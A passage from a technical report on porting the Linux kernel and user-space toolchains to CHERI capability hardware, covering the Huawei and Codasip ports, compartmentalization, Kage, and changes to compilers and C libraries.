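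Even the lower figure probably overstates the benefit. The most common invalid pointer is a null pointer, and an ordinary kernel usually faults on that too. Without those 60 cases, bounds would have stopped about 20% of the Linux flaws. Even when a flaw is blocked, the resulting capability fault inside the kernel may crash the machine. But a simple count understates the importance of out-of-bounds writes, which are among the flaws most useful to an attacker trying to take control of a system. The 87% in Edge's article is not comparable, because it includes the effect of compartmentalization and covers only high-severity flaws.

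Li and colleagues also compared CHERI with Rust, a memory-safe programming language that Linux developers have begun to use. They estimated that Rust would have blocked 84% of 234 Linux driver flaws, while CHERI would have blocked 38%, or 70% with revocation. However, using Rust would mean rewriting the drivers.

Their study did not measure speed. CheriBSD's developers kept the hybrid kernel partly to compare its performance with that of the all-capability kernel, as Randal and colleagues note in the CHERI Alliance's roadmap for Linux.

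### Huawei's port

On 28 September 2022, Huawei engineer Kasatkin (2022) posted *Linux support for RISC-V CHERI* to the Linux RISC-V mailing list, announcing that Huawei had published its work with Fraunhofer and thanking Cambridge for its support. At the time, CHERI processors for RISC-V existed only as experimental designs on reprogrammable chips.

The developers adapted the core kernel, memory management, RISC-V startup code and some drivers, according to *Exploring CHERI, RISC-V Linux Ecosystem* by The Good Penguin, a company that maintains software for Morello. They also changed the program loader to handle pure-capability programs. In some places they had to correct kernel code that read beyond an object's bounds, often only because of compiler optimisations.

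In *Cherifying Linux*, Wang, Kasatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the recurring problems they found in Linux code during their port, and the solutions. They believe theirs was the first successful port of a full Linux system to CHERI hardware. That depends on what counts as full, because Arm released a Linux environment with a hybrid kernel for Morello in 2022. Wang and colleagues also report their port's effect on performance, which Almatary and colleagues had not yet measured for their own port.

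In June 2025, The Good Penguin rebuilt the published code and started it in the QEMU emulator. The only fix it describes was updating one package's version number. This is good evidence that outsiders can use the code, but little evidence about the all-capability kernel, because the company chose a configuration with a hybrid kernel and pure-capability programs.

### Why rebuilding pointers from integers is unsafe

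According to the CHERI Alliance's *Prior work on Linux adaptation*, the kernel and programs in Huawei's port appear to frequently turn integers back into capabilities without setting suitable bounds. The Alliance concludes that this makes the port's spatial protection ineffective.

The example it gives is `mmap`. Under PCuABI, the kernel creates a capability for the new memory and returns it. In Huawei's port, the C library's wrapper function does that job inside the program. A simplified version, which is not Huawei's actual code, would look like this:

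```c
long  addr = syscall(SYS_mmap, /* ... */);         /* a plain number */
void *p    = cheri_address_set(all_memory, addr);  /* now a valid pointer */
return cheri_bounds_set(p, len);                   /* narrowed to the request */
```

The caller gets a pointer with the right bounds, and an overflow through that pointer still causes a fault. But the wrapper can create the pointer only if the program holds `all_memory`, a capability that covers every address where the kernel might place a mapping. Other code in the program can use the same capability, or call the wrapper with a different number, to reach memory it should not. Because the kernel has given the program too much authority, the wrapper cannot enforce a limit on hostile code.

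Rebuilding a pointer from its address also defeats the tag. Normally, if an attacker overwrites a stored pointer with the address of a secret key, the hardware clears the tag, and the program faults when it tries to use the pointer. If the program stores only the number `addr` and rebuilds the pointer from it, the attacker can replace `addr` with the key's address, and the program will turn it into a valid capability for the key.

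The same applies inside the kernel. If a driver keeps a buffer's address in a `long` and rebuilds a broad capability every time it needs the buffer, an attacker who changes the `long` can choose where the driver reads or writes. The kernel would have the larger pointers of a pure-capability system but no more protection for that buffer than ordinary Linux.

Wang and colleagues may have ported a full system, as they claim, even if this criticism is right. A kernel can boot, run programs and pass ordinary tests with bounds that are too wide, because the extra width doesn't affect correct programs. Randal and colleagues accept the port as evidence that Linux can run on CHERI-RISC-V, but not as a sound basis for further work.

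The Alliance does not say how many places have the problem, and some of the people who wrote its criticism worked on competing ports. Some rebuilding of capabilities from integers is unavoidable. Almatary and colleagues did it in their own kernel's program loader, because the standard format for program files stores addresses as integers. The danger depends on how broad the resulting capability is and whether an attacker can influence the integer.

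The Alliance also cites "serious policy" reasons for not using Huawei's code. The roadmap elsewhere calls these legal reasons, but the Alliance does not explain them. Because of this objection, the CHERI Linux project would have needed a different starting point even if the bounds had been corrected.

### Linux without a memory-management unit

Almatary and colleagues chose a version of Linux for embedded devices that have no MMU or do not use it. Their paper, written for a workshop on aviation software, discusses aircraft and cars, where unpredictable delays from memory management can be a problem. Without an active MMU, the kernel and all programs share one address space. The processor may still distinguish kernel mode from user mode, but ordinary Linux cannot stop one program from reading another's memory.

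Starting from Linux 6.1, they compiled the kernel and all user programs as pure-capability code and ran them in QEMU. The system could start a shell, use BusyBox's tools and load simple kernel modules, which are pieces of kernel code such as drivers that an administrator can add while the system is running. They counted these changes to the kernel:

| Kernel change | Lines added | Lines deleted |
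|---|---|---|
| Startup and other low-level code | 1,926 | 893 |
| System calls | 553 | 543 |
| Compartments for modules | 468 | 28 |
| Pointers stored as integers | 324 | 280 |
| Padding, string functions and other fixes | 46 | 36 |
| Creating capabilities from addresses | 26 | 13 |
| Build system | 3 | 3 |
| Allocators | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,346 | 1,796 |

The C library needed another 583 new lines, the run-time linker 97 and BusyBox 11. These are small numbers for Linux, but they cover only the code used by a minimal configuration. They also exclude much of the work needed for a server, because a kernel without an MMU does not manage page tables or swap individual pages to disk.

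Most of the pointer changes concerned integer types. Linux's red-black trees, for example, store the address of a node's parent and the node's colour in one `unsigned long`, with the colour in the lowest bit. On CHERI, that field has to become a `uintptr_t` or a similar type. Memory management and two other tree structures had the same kind of problem.

String functions failed for a different reason. To save time, Linux's versions read eight bytes at once, even near the end of a string. If a buffer holds only `"eth0"` and its final null, five bytes in total, the read extends three bytes past the end. This is usually harmless on an ordinary machine, but it causes a fault when the capability's bounds match the buffer exactly. Almatary and colleagues switched to slower functions that read one byte at a time.

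Almatary and colleagues list no changed lines for allocators in the kernel. This is puzzling, because they write that memory allocators have to return bounded capabilities, and they count 18 changed lines for this in the C library. They may have counted the kernel's changes under another heading, such as pointers. If the kernel's object allocator was unchanged, its objects would not have their own bounds, and an overflow like the one in the sensor driver's label could go undetected. The paper's claim of "complete spatial memory safety" would then be too strong.

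### Separate tables for modules and programs

A module in ordinary Linux can reach all kernel memory. In Almatary's port, each module can have its own capability table, which lists only the functions and variables that the module defines or uses. A compiler option makes the module find all of these through the table. The module cannot construct a pointer to anything else, because it has no capability from which to derive one.

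Suppose that the sensor driver is such a module and calls a function in another compartment:

1. The driver loads the entry for that function from its table. The entry points to a small read-only piece of code, a *trampoline*.
2. The trampoline saves the driver's registers and the identity of its compartment.
3. It switches to the other compartment's capability table and identity. It can also limit the part of the stack that the function may use.
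4. It jumps to the function through a capability that it keeps for this purpose.
5. When the function returns, the trampoline restores the driver's registers, table and identity, and the driver continues.

The driver passes capabilities to kernel functions, so a function that uses them stays within the driver's bounds. Leaf's confined eBPF programs passed plain addresses instead. Each compartment can also have its own policy for handling faults, so an error in one driver need not stop the whole system.

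User programs have separate tables too. The kernel gives a new program one capability for its loaded code and data and another for its stack. Startup code derives narrower capabilities from the first one and fills in the program's table. To get more memory, the program calls `mmap`, which in this port returns a bounded capability without access to privileged registers. Programs communicate through Linux's normal mechanisms and do not call each other through trampolines.

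This isolation is weaker than an MMU's in one respect. A program can keep its pointer to memory it has returned to the kernel, and the kernel may then give that memory to another program. The old capability remains valid, so the first program could apparently read the second one's data. With an MMU, the access would fault because the kernel would have removed the page from the first program's address space. Revocation would also prevent this, but the port does not have it.

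Almatary and colleagues tested only whether the system worked. They planned to measure its speed on real hardware, reproduce known Linux vulnerabilities and test how well the design scales to many programs and modules. They had not tried field-level bounds or temporal safety, and they still planned to add networking. Their results support the claim that a small Linux system can run entirely on capabilities, but they still needed to run an attack to test the claim that a malicious driver could not bring the system down.

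### From CheriBSD to a full Linux kernel

According to Randal and colleagues, Mazzinghi's 2024 draft dissertation, *CHERI Memory Safety in the CheriBSD kernel*, includes an initial analysis of the work needed to reproduce the CheriBSD kernel's protection in Linux. The CHERI Alliance's *Technical reports* lists the draft as available on request.

In their paper, Mazzinghi, Almatary and Watson discuss two lessons from CheriBSD. Its virtual-memory code needed new abstractions so that every mapping has a start and length that capability bounds can express. Field-level bounds caused trouble mainly in code that used `container_of`. The three expect Linux developers to be able to handle those cases with annotations, as CheriBSD's developers did.

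The amount of code will be a larger obstacle in Linux. Version 6.17 has more than 40 million lines, and Li and colleagues estimate that device drivers make up about 70% of the code. If Linux drivers resemble CheriBSD's, most will need only a few changed lines each, but Linux code often stores pointers in `long`, which may increase the number of changes.

Randal and colleagues recommend starting from Arm's Morello kernel, the most mature existing port. Developers would then convert its internal pointers to capabilities and make the result portable between Morello and RISC-V.

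## The RISC-V pure-capability kernel, 2025–2026

Codasip, which designs RISC-V processors with CHERI, has followed much of this plan. Edge reports that Codasip's engineers began with Arm's hybrid Morello kernel, then wrote a clean implementation in which every pointer is a capability. They kept PCuABI as the kernel-user ABI. Their kernel is now the RISC-V part of CHERI Linux, the CHERI Alliance's successor to Morello Linux. According to The Capable Hub's *Getting started with CHERI Linux on RISC-V*, CHERI Linux also includes many of the patches written for Morello.

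Codasip's kernel addresses the main weakness of Arm's, which had little protection for its own memory. When a program calls `write`, Codasip's kernel copies the data using capabilities for both the program's buffer and its own, so the processor can also stop an overrun of the kernel's buffer.

A pure-capability kernel also doesn't need some of Arm's special types. Arm needed `user_uintptr_t` because pointers had different sizes in the kernel and the program. Here the sizes match, and only ordinary 64-bit programs need a conversion.

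### From Linux 6.10 to 6.18

| Date | Linux version | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6.10 | Two thirds of the standard Linux Test Project tests pass |
| August 2025 | 6.16 | The kernel runs in pure-capability mode, with some tests still failing |
| December 2025 | 6.16 | The Capable Hub builds the public code and boots it in an emulator |
| January 2026 | 6.18 | Some unmodified 64-bit programs run |
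| March 2026 | Not stated | The `perf` profiler works |

Shaw (2025) reports in *CHERI Linux* that, as of April 2025, the port changed 4,133 files, adding 115,253 lines and deleting 17,312. That is far more than Almatary's minimal kernel needed, partly because Codasip's team was compiling nearly every driver and option in Linux, although it had not tested all of them. The total also included support for older drafts of the CHERI-RISC-V standard, which the team planned to remove.

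The Linux Test Project mostly checks whether system calls behave as programs expect, so the results measure compatibility more than security. Shaw said in August 2025 that the aim for now was functionality and that more advanced security would come later.

Accounts of when the code became public differ slightly. Shaw told the Linux Security Summit in August 2025 that the CHERI Alliance's repository held a 6.10 kernel and would soon have 6.16. The Capable Hub's *Linux* dates the publication of Codasip's RISC-V work to late 2025. The Capable Hub is a non-profit engineering organisation with British government funding, and Codasip is one of the three companies on its board.

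The Capable Hub's engineers built the 6.16 kernel on 16 December 2025 and started it in the QEMU emulator. Its first message showed a root capability with read, write and execute permission for the entire 64-bit address range, which is normal at startup. Another message confirmed that the kernel was using PCuABI. The kernel then stopped because the engineers had not supplied a file system with programs to run. A suitable C library had only just become public.

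The 6.18 version followed on 26 January 2026, eight weeks after the official Linux 6.18. It targets draft 0.9.3 of the CHERI-RISC-V standard. CHERI Linux is also meant to support Morello, but the Morello kernel was then still a separate branch based on Linux 6.7, from January 2024. The Capable Hub warns that developers may rewrite the history of the CHERI Linux code, which makes it awkward for others to build on.

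Public accounts from later in 2026 are scarce, so the January version and a set of conference talks in March are the best guide to the kernel's state in December. The talks show that CHERI Linux also runs on processors other than Codasip's. Woodruff (2026) reports in *CVA6 CHERI Performance* that Capabilities Limited had booted it on a CHERI version of CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. Murray (2026) describes in *The Capable Hub* an automatic test that loads this core onto a reprogrammable chip, boots Linux and checks that a command prompt appears.

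### What the code changes do to bounds

The most widespread problem is that Linux often stores pointers as `unsigned long`. If developers change such a field to `uintptr_t`, the pointer keeps its bounds, which is the best result for security. But they cannot use a global search and replace, because Linux also uses `unsigned long` for counters, lengths and page numbers, and turning all of these into capabilities would double their size for no benefit. Developers have to work out which fields can hold a pointer. Rebuilding the pointer from its address is a shortcut, but it loses the original bounds, as in Huawei's port.

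Structure size and alignment cause a second group of changes. Edge notes that some kernel code assumes a particular pointer size in its structures. For example, a driver framework might give each request 24 bytes of scratch space, enough for three ordinary pointers. Three capabilities take 48 bytes, so a driver that still stores all three would overwrite the next 24 bytes, which belong to other fields of the same request. The processor would not raise a fault, because the bounds of the pointer used for the write cover the whole request. The developer has to find the assumption and enlarge the space.

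Larger structures rarely make bounds less precise. The size of a structure that contains capabilities is normally a multiple of 16 bytes. By the *Programming Guide*'s formula, bounds need steps coarser than 16 bytes only for objects of 16 KiB or more, and most kernel structures are much smaller.

The conversions that do the most damage to bounds involve physical memory. Shaw gives `virt_to_phys()` as an example of code that forces the team to generate capabilities from integer addresses. The function takes a kernel pointer and returns the physical address behind it, which a device might need. The trouble comes when the kernel has to go back the other way:

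```c
phys_addr_t a = virt_to_phys(buf);   /* a number, with no bounds       */
char *again   = phys_to_virt(a);     /* a capability, but how wide?    */
```

If `buf` covered 64 bytes, `a` does not record that length, so `phys_to_virt()` has the same problem as CheriBSD's `PHYS_TO_DMAP`. Even a capability for a single 4 KiB page would leave the page's other 4,032 bytes open to an overflow. Only a caller that supplies the length or keeps the original capability can get the 64-byte bounds back.

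Shaw says the team tries to make bounds as small as possible but does not say how many conversions still return wider ones. CheriBSD's record suggests that cleaning up these conversions takes years.

Exact bounds can also be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that CheriBSD sets the bounds for a program's file path from the length of the string. If an attacker found a mistake in such a length calculation, the processor would enforce the wrong limit.

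In April 2025, Codasip also planned to follow CheriBSD in adding bounds for individual fields, which would catch the scratch-space overflow.

### Features that work, partly work or are missing

Shaw described the kernel's features in April and August 2025, and other accounts cover a few of them up to March 2026. The April list does not distinguish fully disabled features from partly disabled ones.

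| Feature | April 2025, Linux 6.10 | August 2025, Linux 6.16 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, USB and networking | In testing on real hardware | Working | None |
| Graphics | In testing on real hardware | An old X11 system works | None |
| eBPF | Fully or partly disabled | Working, but user-space support missing | None |
| Loadable modules | Fully or partly disabled | Work on compartments for modules planned | None |
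| KVM, for hosting virtual machines | Fully or partly disabled | Not mentioned | None |
| Running as a virtual machine | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Demonstrated, November 2025 |
| ACPI and EFI | Fully or partly disabled | Not mentioned | None |
| InfiniBand | Fully or partly disabled | Not mentioned | None |
| NTFS3, kexec, relocatable kernel, jump labels | Fully or partly disabled | Not mentioned | None |
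| Ordinary 64-bit programs | A "hybrid kernel ABI" planned | Not mentioned | Some run, January 2026 |
| Capability flags for `mmap` | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Some missing, March 2026 |
| Profiling with `perf` | Profiling support planned | Not mentioned | Working, March 2026 |
| Tracing and fuzzing tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In progress, March 2026 |
| Bounds for individual fields | Planned | Not mentioned | None |

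The two accounts from 2025 differ most clearly on eBPF. Shaw listed it among the disabled features in April and among the working ones in August. The team may have fixed it while moving to 6.16. But in the August talk Shaw also called eBPF support in user space a "big ticket item" still to do, because the compiler for eBPF programs does not support capabilities. Existing eBPF programs also pose a compatibility problem. Most likely, the kernel's own eBPF code ran by August, but programs built with the usual tools could not yet use it properly.

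It is also unclear how well the kernel supports loadable modules. Basic support had probably improved since April, because plans to put modules into compartments would make little sense if the kernel could not load them at all. In March 2026 Shaw planned a new kernel module to take snapshots of the capabilities in memory, which is another hint that loading works, though Linux can also build a module directly into the kernel.

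Several of the features disabled in April 2025 rewrite the kernel's code or adjust its addresses. Jump labels, for example, speed up rarely used checks by replacing instructions while the kernel runs. In a pure-capability kernel, replacing instructions requires write access to memory that other code should only execute, and each replaced address may need a new capability. This is probably why the team left such features for later.

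Other gaps matter more to a server. Server firmware uses the ACPI standard to describe the hardware and the EFI standard to start the operating system. Randal and colleagues say that nobody had begun adding CHERI support to the programs that boot a machine through UEFI, the current form of EFI. InfiniBand, a fast network that connects many GPU servers, lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Randal and colleagues expect such writes to need careful analysis because of their effect on tags.

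CHERI Linux can run as a virtual machine but can't host CHERI virtual machines. *Poster highlights* (Eftimakis, 2025) describes a demonstration in which CHERI versions of Linux and FreeBSD ran side by side as virtual machines. The hypervisor was a CHERI version of seL4, a very small kernel designed for strong isolation. Hosting virtual machines on Linux requires KVM. Arm had started porting KVM to its Morello kernel, but that version could run only ordinary Arm guests.

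The Capable Hub says that some driver `ioctl` commands are still missing for ordinary 64-bit programs. Metzger and Davis (2026), in *Portable CHERI OS APIs*, want to reduce a few differences between CheriBSD and CHERI Linux that affect pure-capability programs. An out-of-bounds access produces a SIGPROT signal on CheriBSD but the usual SIGSEGV on CHERI Linux. CHERI Linux also lacks some capability-related `mmap` flags, which Metzger and Davis do not name. If `PROT_MAX` were one of them, a program could not reserve inaccessible memory and make it writable later in the way PCuABI specifies.

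### Speed on Codasip's X730

All the published performance figures for this kernel's main processor, the X730, come from Codasip, which sells it. Codasip can also build the design without CHERI, and calls that version the A730. Shaw said in August 2025 that CHERI added less than 5% to the silicon area and did not lower the maximum clock speed. The CHERI instructions added 3.8% overhead, and the total performance loss for CHERI code was under 5%. Edge's report does not name the programs Codasip used to measure this, so the figure may not hold for server workloads.

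*CHERI performance* (Shaw, 2026) describes how Codasip ran both pure-capability and ordinary code on a four-core X730 loaded onto a reprogrammable chip. Because both ran on the same processor, the comparison isolates the overhead of larger pointers and extra instructions, but does not measure any overhead that the CHERI hardware imposes on ordinary code.

One small benchmark, `crc32`, showed a clear cause of slowdown. It calculates a checksum with the help of a lookup table, which is a global variable. These are the instructions that find the table, with comments added:

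```
auipc a0, 0          # ordinary code: calculate the table's address
mv    s2, a0         # copy it to another register

auipc cs2, 0         # pure-capability code: find the stored capability
lc    cs2, 0(cs2)    # load it from memory
```

Ordinary code can calculate the table's address from its own position, but pure-capability code needs a capability with the table's bounds, which it has to load from memory. The benchmark does this many times. Access to global variables had also added overhead in the 2019 CheriABI tests. Codasip was working on a compiler optimisation in March 2026.

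String functions offered larger gains. Codasip rewrote them to use Zbb, a common set of RISC-V instructions that can, among other things, check several bytes at once for the zero that ends a string. The test processor ran at 100 MHz:

| Function and test | Before, MiB/s | After, MiB/s | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strlen`, long strings | 21.84 | 132.73 | 6.08 |
| `strchr`, long strings | 28.55 | 101.70 | 3.56 |
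| `strcmp`, long aligned strings | 24.69 | 71.86 | 2.91 |
| `strlen`, short strings | 16.84 | 24.80 | 1.47 |
| `strcmp`, short unaligned strings | 16.29 | 13.68 | 0.84 |
| `strcmp`, long unaligned strings | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.06 |

These results compare new CHERI code with older CHERI code, so they do not measure how either performs against a system without CHERI. They show that part of CHERI's apparent overhead came from unoptimised software. Comparing long strings that start at unaligned addresses remained extremely slow.

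CHERI may eventually speed up memory copying. CHERI processors must be able to move a whole 128-bit capability at once, and `memcpy` can use the same instructions to move ordinary data in larger pieces.

With `perf`, Codasip could also count what the processor did. A run of `mcf`, a benchmark that follows many pointers, took 11.2 seconds and produced these counts:

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| Processor cycles | 1,101,416,923 |
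| Instructions | 464,574,975 |
| Ordinary loads | 50,357,557 |
| Capability loads | 62,124,969 |
| Ordinary stores | 11,996,774 |
| Capability stores | 38,582,162 |

More than half of the loads and about three quarters of the stores moved capabilities, each twice as wide as an ordinary pointer. The processor completed only 0.42 instructions per cycle, which suggests that it spent much of its time waiting, perhaps for memory. Without the same counts for ordinary code, it is impossible to tell how much of the waiting CHERI caused. Shaw listed the effect on the processor's caches for further study.

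Codasip gave the memory allocator in its C library a better hash function, which looked promising in QEMU but did not bring the expected improvement on the reprogrammable chip. The team did not yet know why. In August 2025, Codasip also had no figures for total memory use. Shaw expected the increase to be larger for programs with many pointers than for those that mostly calculate.

### Where the 87% estimate comes from

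Shaw said that memory safety or compartmentalization could mitigate 87% of high-severity kernel flaws. That figure almost certainly comes from HAKC (Hardware-Assisted Kernel Compartmentalization), a research project that Shaw mentioned in the same talk. In 2022, HAKC's developers published an analysis of 508 Linux vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from the previous five years.

They assigned 45% of the flaws to privilege separation, their term for compartmentalization, and 33% to memory safety. These add up to 78%, so the 87% total must include another group of 9%, which probably contains flaws that either method could mitigate. The remaining 13% would then be race conditions, integer overflows and logic errors that neither method addresses directly.

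On this reading, memory safety alone would mitigate between 33% and 42% of the flaws, and more than half of the claimed benefit depends on compartments that Codasip's kernel does not have. The kernel also lacks revocation, so it currently mitigates an even smaller share of the flaws.

Li and colleagues' estimate for memory safety with revocation was higher. Their sample included flaws of all severities, and they classified each flaw partly by its effect. Classifying by effect matters for race conditions, in which two parts of the kernel use the same data at the wrong moment, because a race often ends with one part using memory that the other has freed. Across Linux and FreeBSD, they found that CHERI would block 81% of the flaws caused by races if the kernel had revocation, but only 19% without it.

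HAKC's categories may also understate what CHERI can do, because its developers designed them with other hardware in mind. One attack they describe changes a pointer field in a Linux packet filter object. Ordinary memory safety would not prevent it, because every access stays inside a valid object. They use the attack to argue for compartments. On CHERI, overwriting the pointer with ordinary data would clear its tag, and the kernel would then probably fault when it tried to use the pointer.

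"Mitigate" has a weaker meaning for compartmentalization than for memory safety. A bounds check stops the faulty access, while a compartment lets the attack succeed within one driver and limits what the attacker can reach from there. If that driver handles network traffic or stored files, the attacker may already have what they wanted.

### Whether Linux can have compartments

Elena Reshetova, an organiser of the Linux Security Summit, agreed with Shaw that compartmentalization was the more interesting part of CHERI but doubted that it suited the Linux kernel. She said Linux's designers had never considered compartmentalization, so adding it would be "a pretty fundamental change". Shaw accepted that it would be "very challenging" but thought HAKC's results showed it was "at least to some extent achievable". Codasip's team would start with user-space libraries, where CheriBSD offers a model,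 and also work on kernel modules.

The reason to try this is that Linux gives every driver the authority of the whole kernel. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization*, by Lim, Eyers and colleagues (2024), cites a buffer overflow in a Marvell Wi-Fi driver that could let an attacker run any code in the kernel. The machine's owner may not know the driver is there.

Linux drivers are difficult to isolate because they share data freely with the rest of the kernel. Suppose the sensor driver runs in a compartment with its own capability table. To register itself, it calls a kernel function and receives a pointer to a device object. That object contains pointers to the device's parent, its power-management records and various lists, which contain further pointers, and the driver can follow all of them. Its authority therefore includes every capability it can reach this way, as well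 as those in its table.

The kernel could give a driver a pointer that lacks permission to load other capabilities, but a driver often needs some of the pointers in a shared object. Developers would have to decide, for each structure, what each driver may read and change, and which pointers it may follow. This supports Reshetova's objection, because CHERI can enforce those boundaries with little overhead but doesn't remove the work of defining them.

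Research on other hardware supports this. Lim and colleagues compare 12 systems that confine untrusted parts of a kernel. In nine of them, including HAKC, developers had to define the boundaries by hand. HAKC's evidence for CHERI is indirect because it uses different Arm features, which attach codes to pointers and labels to memory.

The protection a driver compartment must provide depends on the threat. Lim and colleagues distinguish drivers that are merely buggy, drivers that an attacker can exploit, and drivers that are malicious from the start. A compartment that prevents accidental writes elsewhere would contain many buggy drivers. A malicious driver can look for kernel functions to exploit by passing unexpected arguments, so every function it is allowed to call has to check its arguments. Keeping the machine running after a driver fails is also hard, because the driver may hold locks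 or have left shared data half changed.

Randal and colleagues describe kernel compartmentalization as research that may not be a short-term engineering goal for CHERI Linux, but they advise developers to keep its requirements in mind while adding memory safety. CheriBSD has an early prototype, and Almatary's small Linux system can sandbox simple modules, so Shaw's "to some extent" is a fair description for self-contained drivers. Nobody has yet shown that compartmentalization works for a large driver in a full Linux kernel on CHERI.

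### Kage, a software alternative

Google and Stanford University have a rival method that does not need CHERI hardware. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026), presented in October, describes an experimental part of the Linux kernel that runs drivers in sandboxes enforced by the drivers' own machine code. The drivers still run in the kernel's address space and at its privilege level, so calls between a driver and the kernel still have little overhead.

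Kage uses Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a feature of the LLVM compiler tools. The compiler generates code that can access memory only within the driver's region, with similar limits on jumps. Such systems typically enforce the memory limit by replacing the upper part of each address just before the access. If a 4 GiB sandbox began at 0x500000000, a stray write to 0x912345678 would go to 0x512345678.

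Before the kernel runs a driver, a separate verifier checks its machine code for these restrictions. A faulty or malicious compiler therefore cannot break the sandbox by leaving one out, unless an error in the verifier lets the omission through.

Kage also replaces any pointer that the kernel passes to a driver with an opaque handle, which the driver can give back but cannot use to access memory. It checks calls automatically against data type descriptions already in the kernel. The handles avoid the problem of the device object, because a driver with only a handle cannot follow the pointers inside the object. But a driver that needs to read or change the object must call a kernel function, and someone has to make sure that function is safe.

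If the sensor driver tries to copy past the end of its label, a pure-capability kernel with correct bounds stops the copy there. Under Kage, the copy continues and corrupts the driver's own data, but it cannot reach the rest of the kernel. Kage does not protect against memory errors in the core kernel or in user programs, but unlike CHERI, it could protect servers already in use. A CHERI kernel could in principle use both methods.

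Accounts differ on what Kage can do so far. According to Yedidia's summary of the talk, the prototype can sandbox simple modules that only perform calculations. Support for device registers, shared buffers, direct memory access and interrupts was still to come, and the eventual goal was to sandbox USB, network and possibly GPU drivers. *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that early prototypes had already worked with storage, network and Wi-Fi drivers. The article appeared the day after the talk and may reflect newer results, but it gives no details of those tests. Yedidia's narrower account is safer to rely on, because real drivers for such devices need most of the features it lists as unfinished.

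## Compilers, C libraries and programs, 2021–2026

When The Capable Hub's engineers booted CHERI Linux in December 2025, the kernel stopped because it had no program to run. The Capable Hub says the system still needed a C library that could pass capabilities to the kernel and receive them back. Such a library needs a compiler that generates capability instructions, and programs that use the library need a loader to create their first bounded pointers.

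Linux developers could get a compiler and a C library from two sets of tools. LLVM, which includes the C compiler Clang, works with the small C library musl. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, works with glibc, the C library in most Linux distributions. Work on capability Linux has relied mainly on LLVM and musl.

### What the compiler has to change

Many compiler optimizations assume that a pointer is a number. Anderson's *Capabilities Great and Small* describes which of these optimizations LLVM has to restrict for CHERI.

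When a program reads all three bytes of a three-byte object, an ordinary compiler may replace the three reads with a single four-byte read and discard the extra byte. On CHERI, the wider read crosses the object's upper bound, so a correct program would fault. To save instructions in a loop, the compiler may also start a pointer well outside an array and move it into range as the loop runs. If the pointer starts too far out, it permanently loses its tag, and the loop can fault when it uses the pointer.

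Copying a structure also becomes harder, because the compiler must preserve the tags of any pointers inside. When it cannot determine what the structure contains or whether its address is a multiple of 16, it must call a copying routine that handles every case, which Anderson says can be "large and expensive".

### Pointers that the loader has to create

Program files have no tags, so they cannot contain valid capabilities. This affects even simple global variables:

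```c
int x;
int *p = &x;
```

On an ordinary system, the linker, which combines compiled files into a program, can write the address of `x` into the file as the initial value of `p`. Baldwin and Clarke (2026) explain in *CHERI Linking through the Ages* that on CHERI, software has to derive `p` every time the program starts, even if the program uses no shared libraries. The linker records the location of `p`, the start and size of `x`, an offset within `x`, and the permissions `p` needs. The loader then derives `p` from its capability for the program's writable region, as the startup code in Arm's test programs did.

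CHERI's developers took years to refine this process. At first, compiled code derived pointers to global variables from the default data capability and set no bounds. A later version set bounds but needed five instructions, three of them loads, each time a function used such a pointer. The developers then reduced this to a single load by adding a table that startup code fills in once. For a time, pointers to `const` variables still had write permission, and only the memory-management unit stopped the program from changing the variables.

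With shared libraries, the loader also has to find the size of each variable, because one library may define a variable that another uses. Function pointers have wider bounds than the functions themselves. On Morello, a function uses its program-counter capability to find other functions and the table of global pointers, so the bounds have to cover all of these.

On Linux, the dynamic loader comes with the C library. Developers who choose musl or glibc therefore choose a loader as well.

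### What `malloc` has to remember

`malloc` has to keep a broader capability than those it returns, as does the object allocator in a pure-capability kernel. Arm's version of glibc finds the broader capability through a table that lists the address of each object.

That table initially created a loophole. If a program allocated 64 bytes and gave a library a pointer narrowed to the first 16, the library could pass that pointer to `realloc`, which resizes allocations. `realloc` looked up the address, found the broader capability and could return a pointer to more than the original 16 bytes. Arm engineer Szabolcs Nagy closed the loophole by changing the table to store the exact capability that `malloc` had returned. `free` and `realloc` now reject any pointer that does not match it.

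Other changes dealt with size and alignment. Rounded bounds can leave large gaps in the heap, so Arm's glibc gets a separate mapping from the kernel for each allocation above 256 KiB. As a result, nothing on the ordinary heap needs an alignment of more than 64 bytes on Morello. Nagy also fixed a bug introduced by the new code, in which `realloc` sometimes failed to copy the last bytes of an object to its new location.

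### Why LLVM and musl came first

In May 2021, Arm planned to build a simple Linux environment with LLVM and musl, then a similar one with GCC and glibc, and finally a framework for a basic distribution. LLVM had a long head start because CHERI's developers had begun adapting it around 2014.

Arm published its work on GCC in July 2021. Malcomson (2021), in *[WIP][not for GCC main branch] CHERI/Morello work in GCC update*, reported that the compiler could handle capabilities in C code, but that the team had turned off some features to save time, including C++ support and many optimisations. Malcomson, an Arm engineer, said the priority was to give glibc and kernel developers something useful as early as possible. At that stage, GCC could compile only some simple programs as pure-capability code.

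By late 2022, GCC could compile Arm's version of glibc, but the library needed workarounds for compiler bugs. GCC sometimes replaced a 16-byte copy with a capability load even though the data might not start at a multiple of 16. Nagy (2022), in *work around a gcc bug in _dl_setup_stack_chk_guard*, avoided this in the code that sets up the stack guard, a secret value used to detect overflows. Seo (2022), in *add support for printing CHERI capabilities*, extended the library's `printf` with the format `%#p`, which shows a capability's details as well as its address.

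Arm distributed both sets of tools, but development slowed after that. The CHERI Alliance says the plans for maintaining Morello GCC are unclear. Shaw (2024), in *CHERI Software Ecosystem*, shows how much less software was available for RISC-V than for Morello in November 2024:

| Software | Morello | CHERI-RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ compilers | LLVM 15, early GCC prototype | LLVM 17 |
| musl | 1.2.4 | 1.2.4 |
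| glibc | 2.39 | 2.27, early prototype |
| Rust | Two separate projects | In discussion |
| Python | Python and MicroPython | To do |
| Java | OpenJDK | To do |
| JavaScript | V8 | To do |
| Ada | Available | To do |

Shaw's table covers processors, not operating systems, so an entry under Morello does not mean that the software runs on Morello Linux.

Codasip later published the RISC-V version of musl that The Capable Hub's engineers had lacked. It builds on Arm's version for Morello, according to CHERI Alliance's *CHERI RISC-V Port of musl C Library*. Developers have to install it in stages because LLVM's run-time library needs musl's header files and musl needs that library for linking.

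### Why distributions still need glibc

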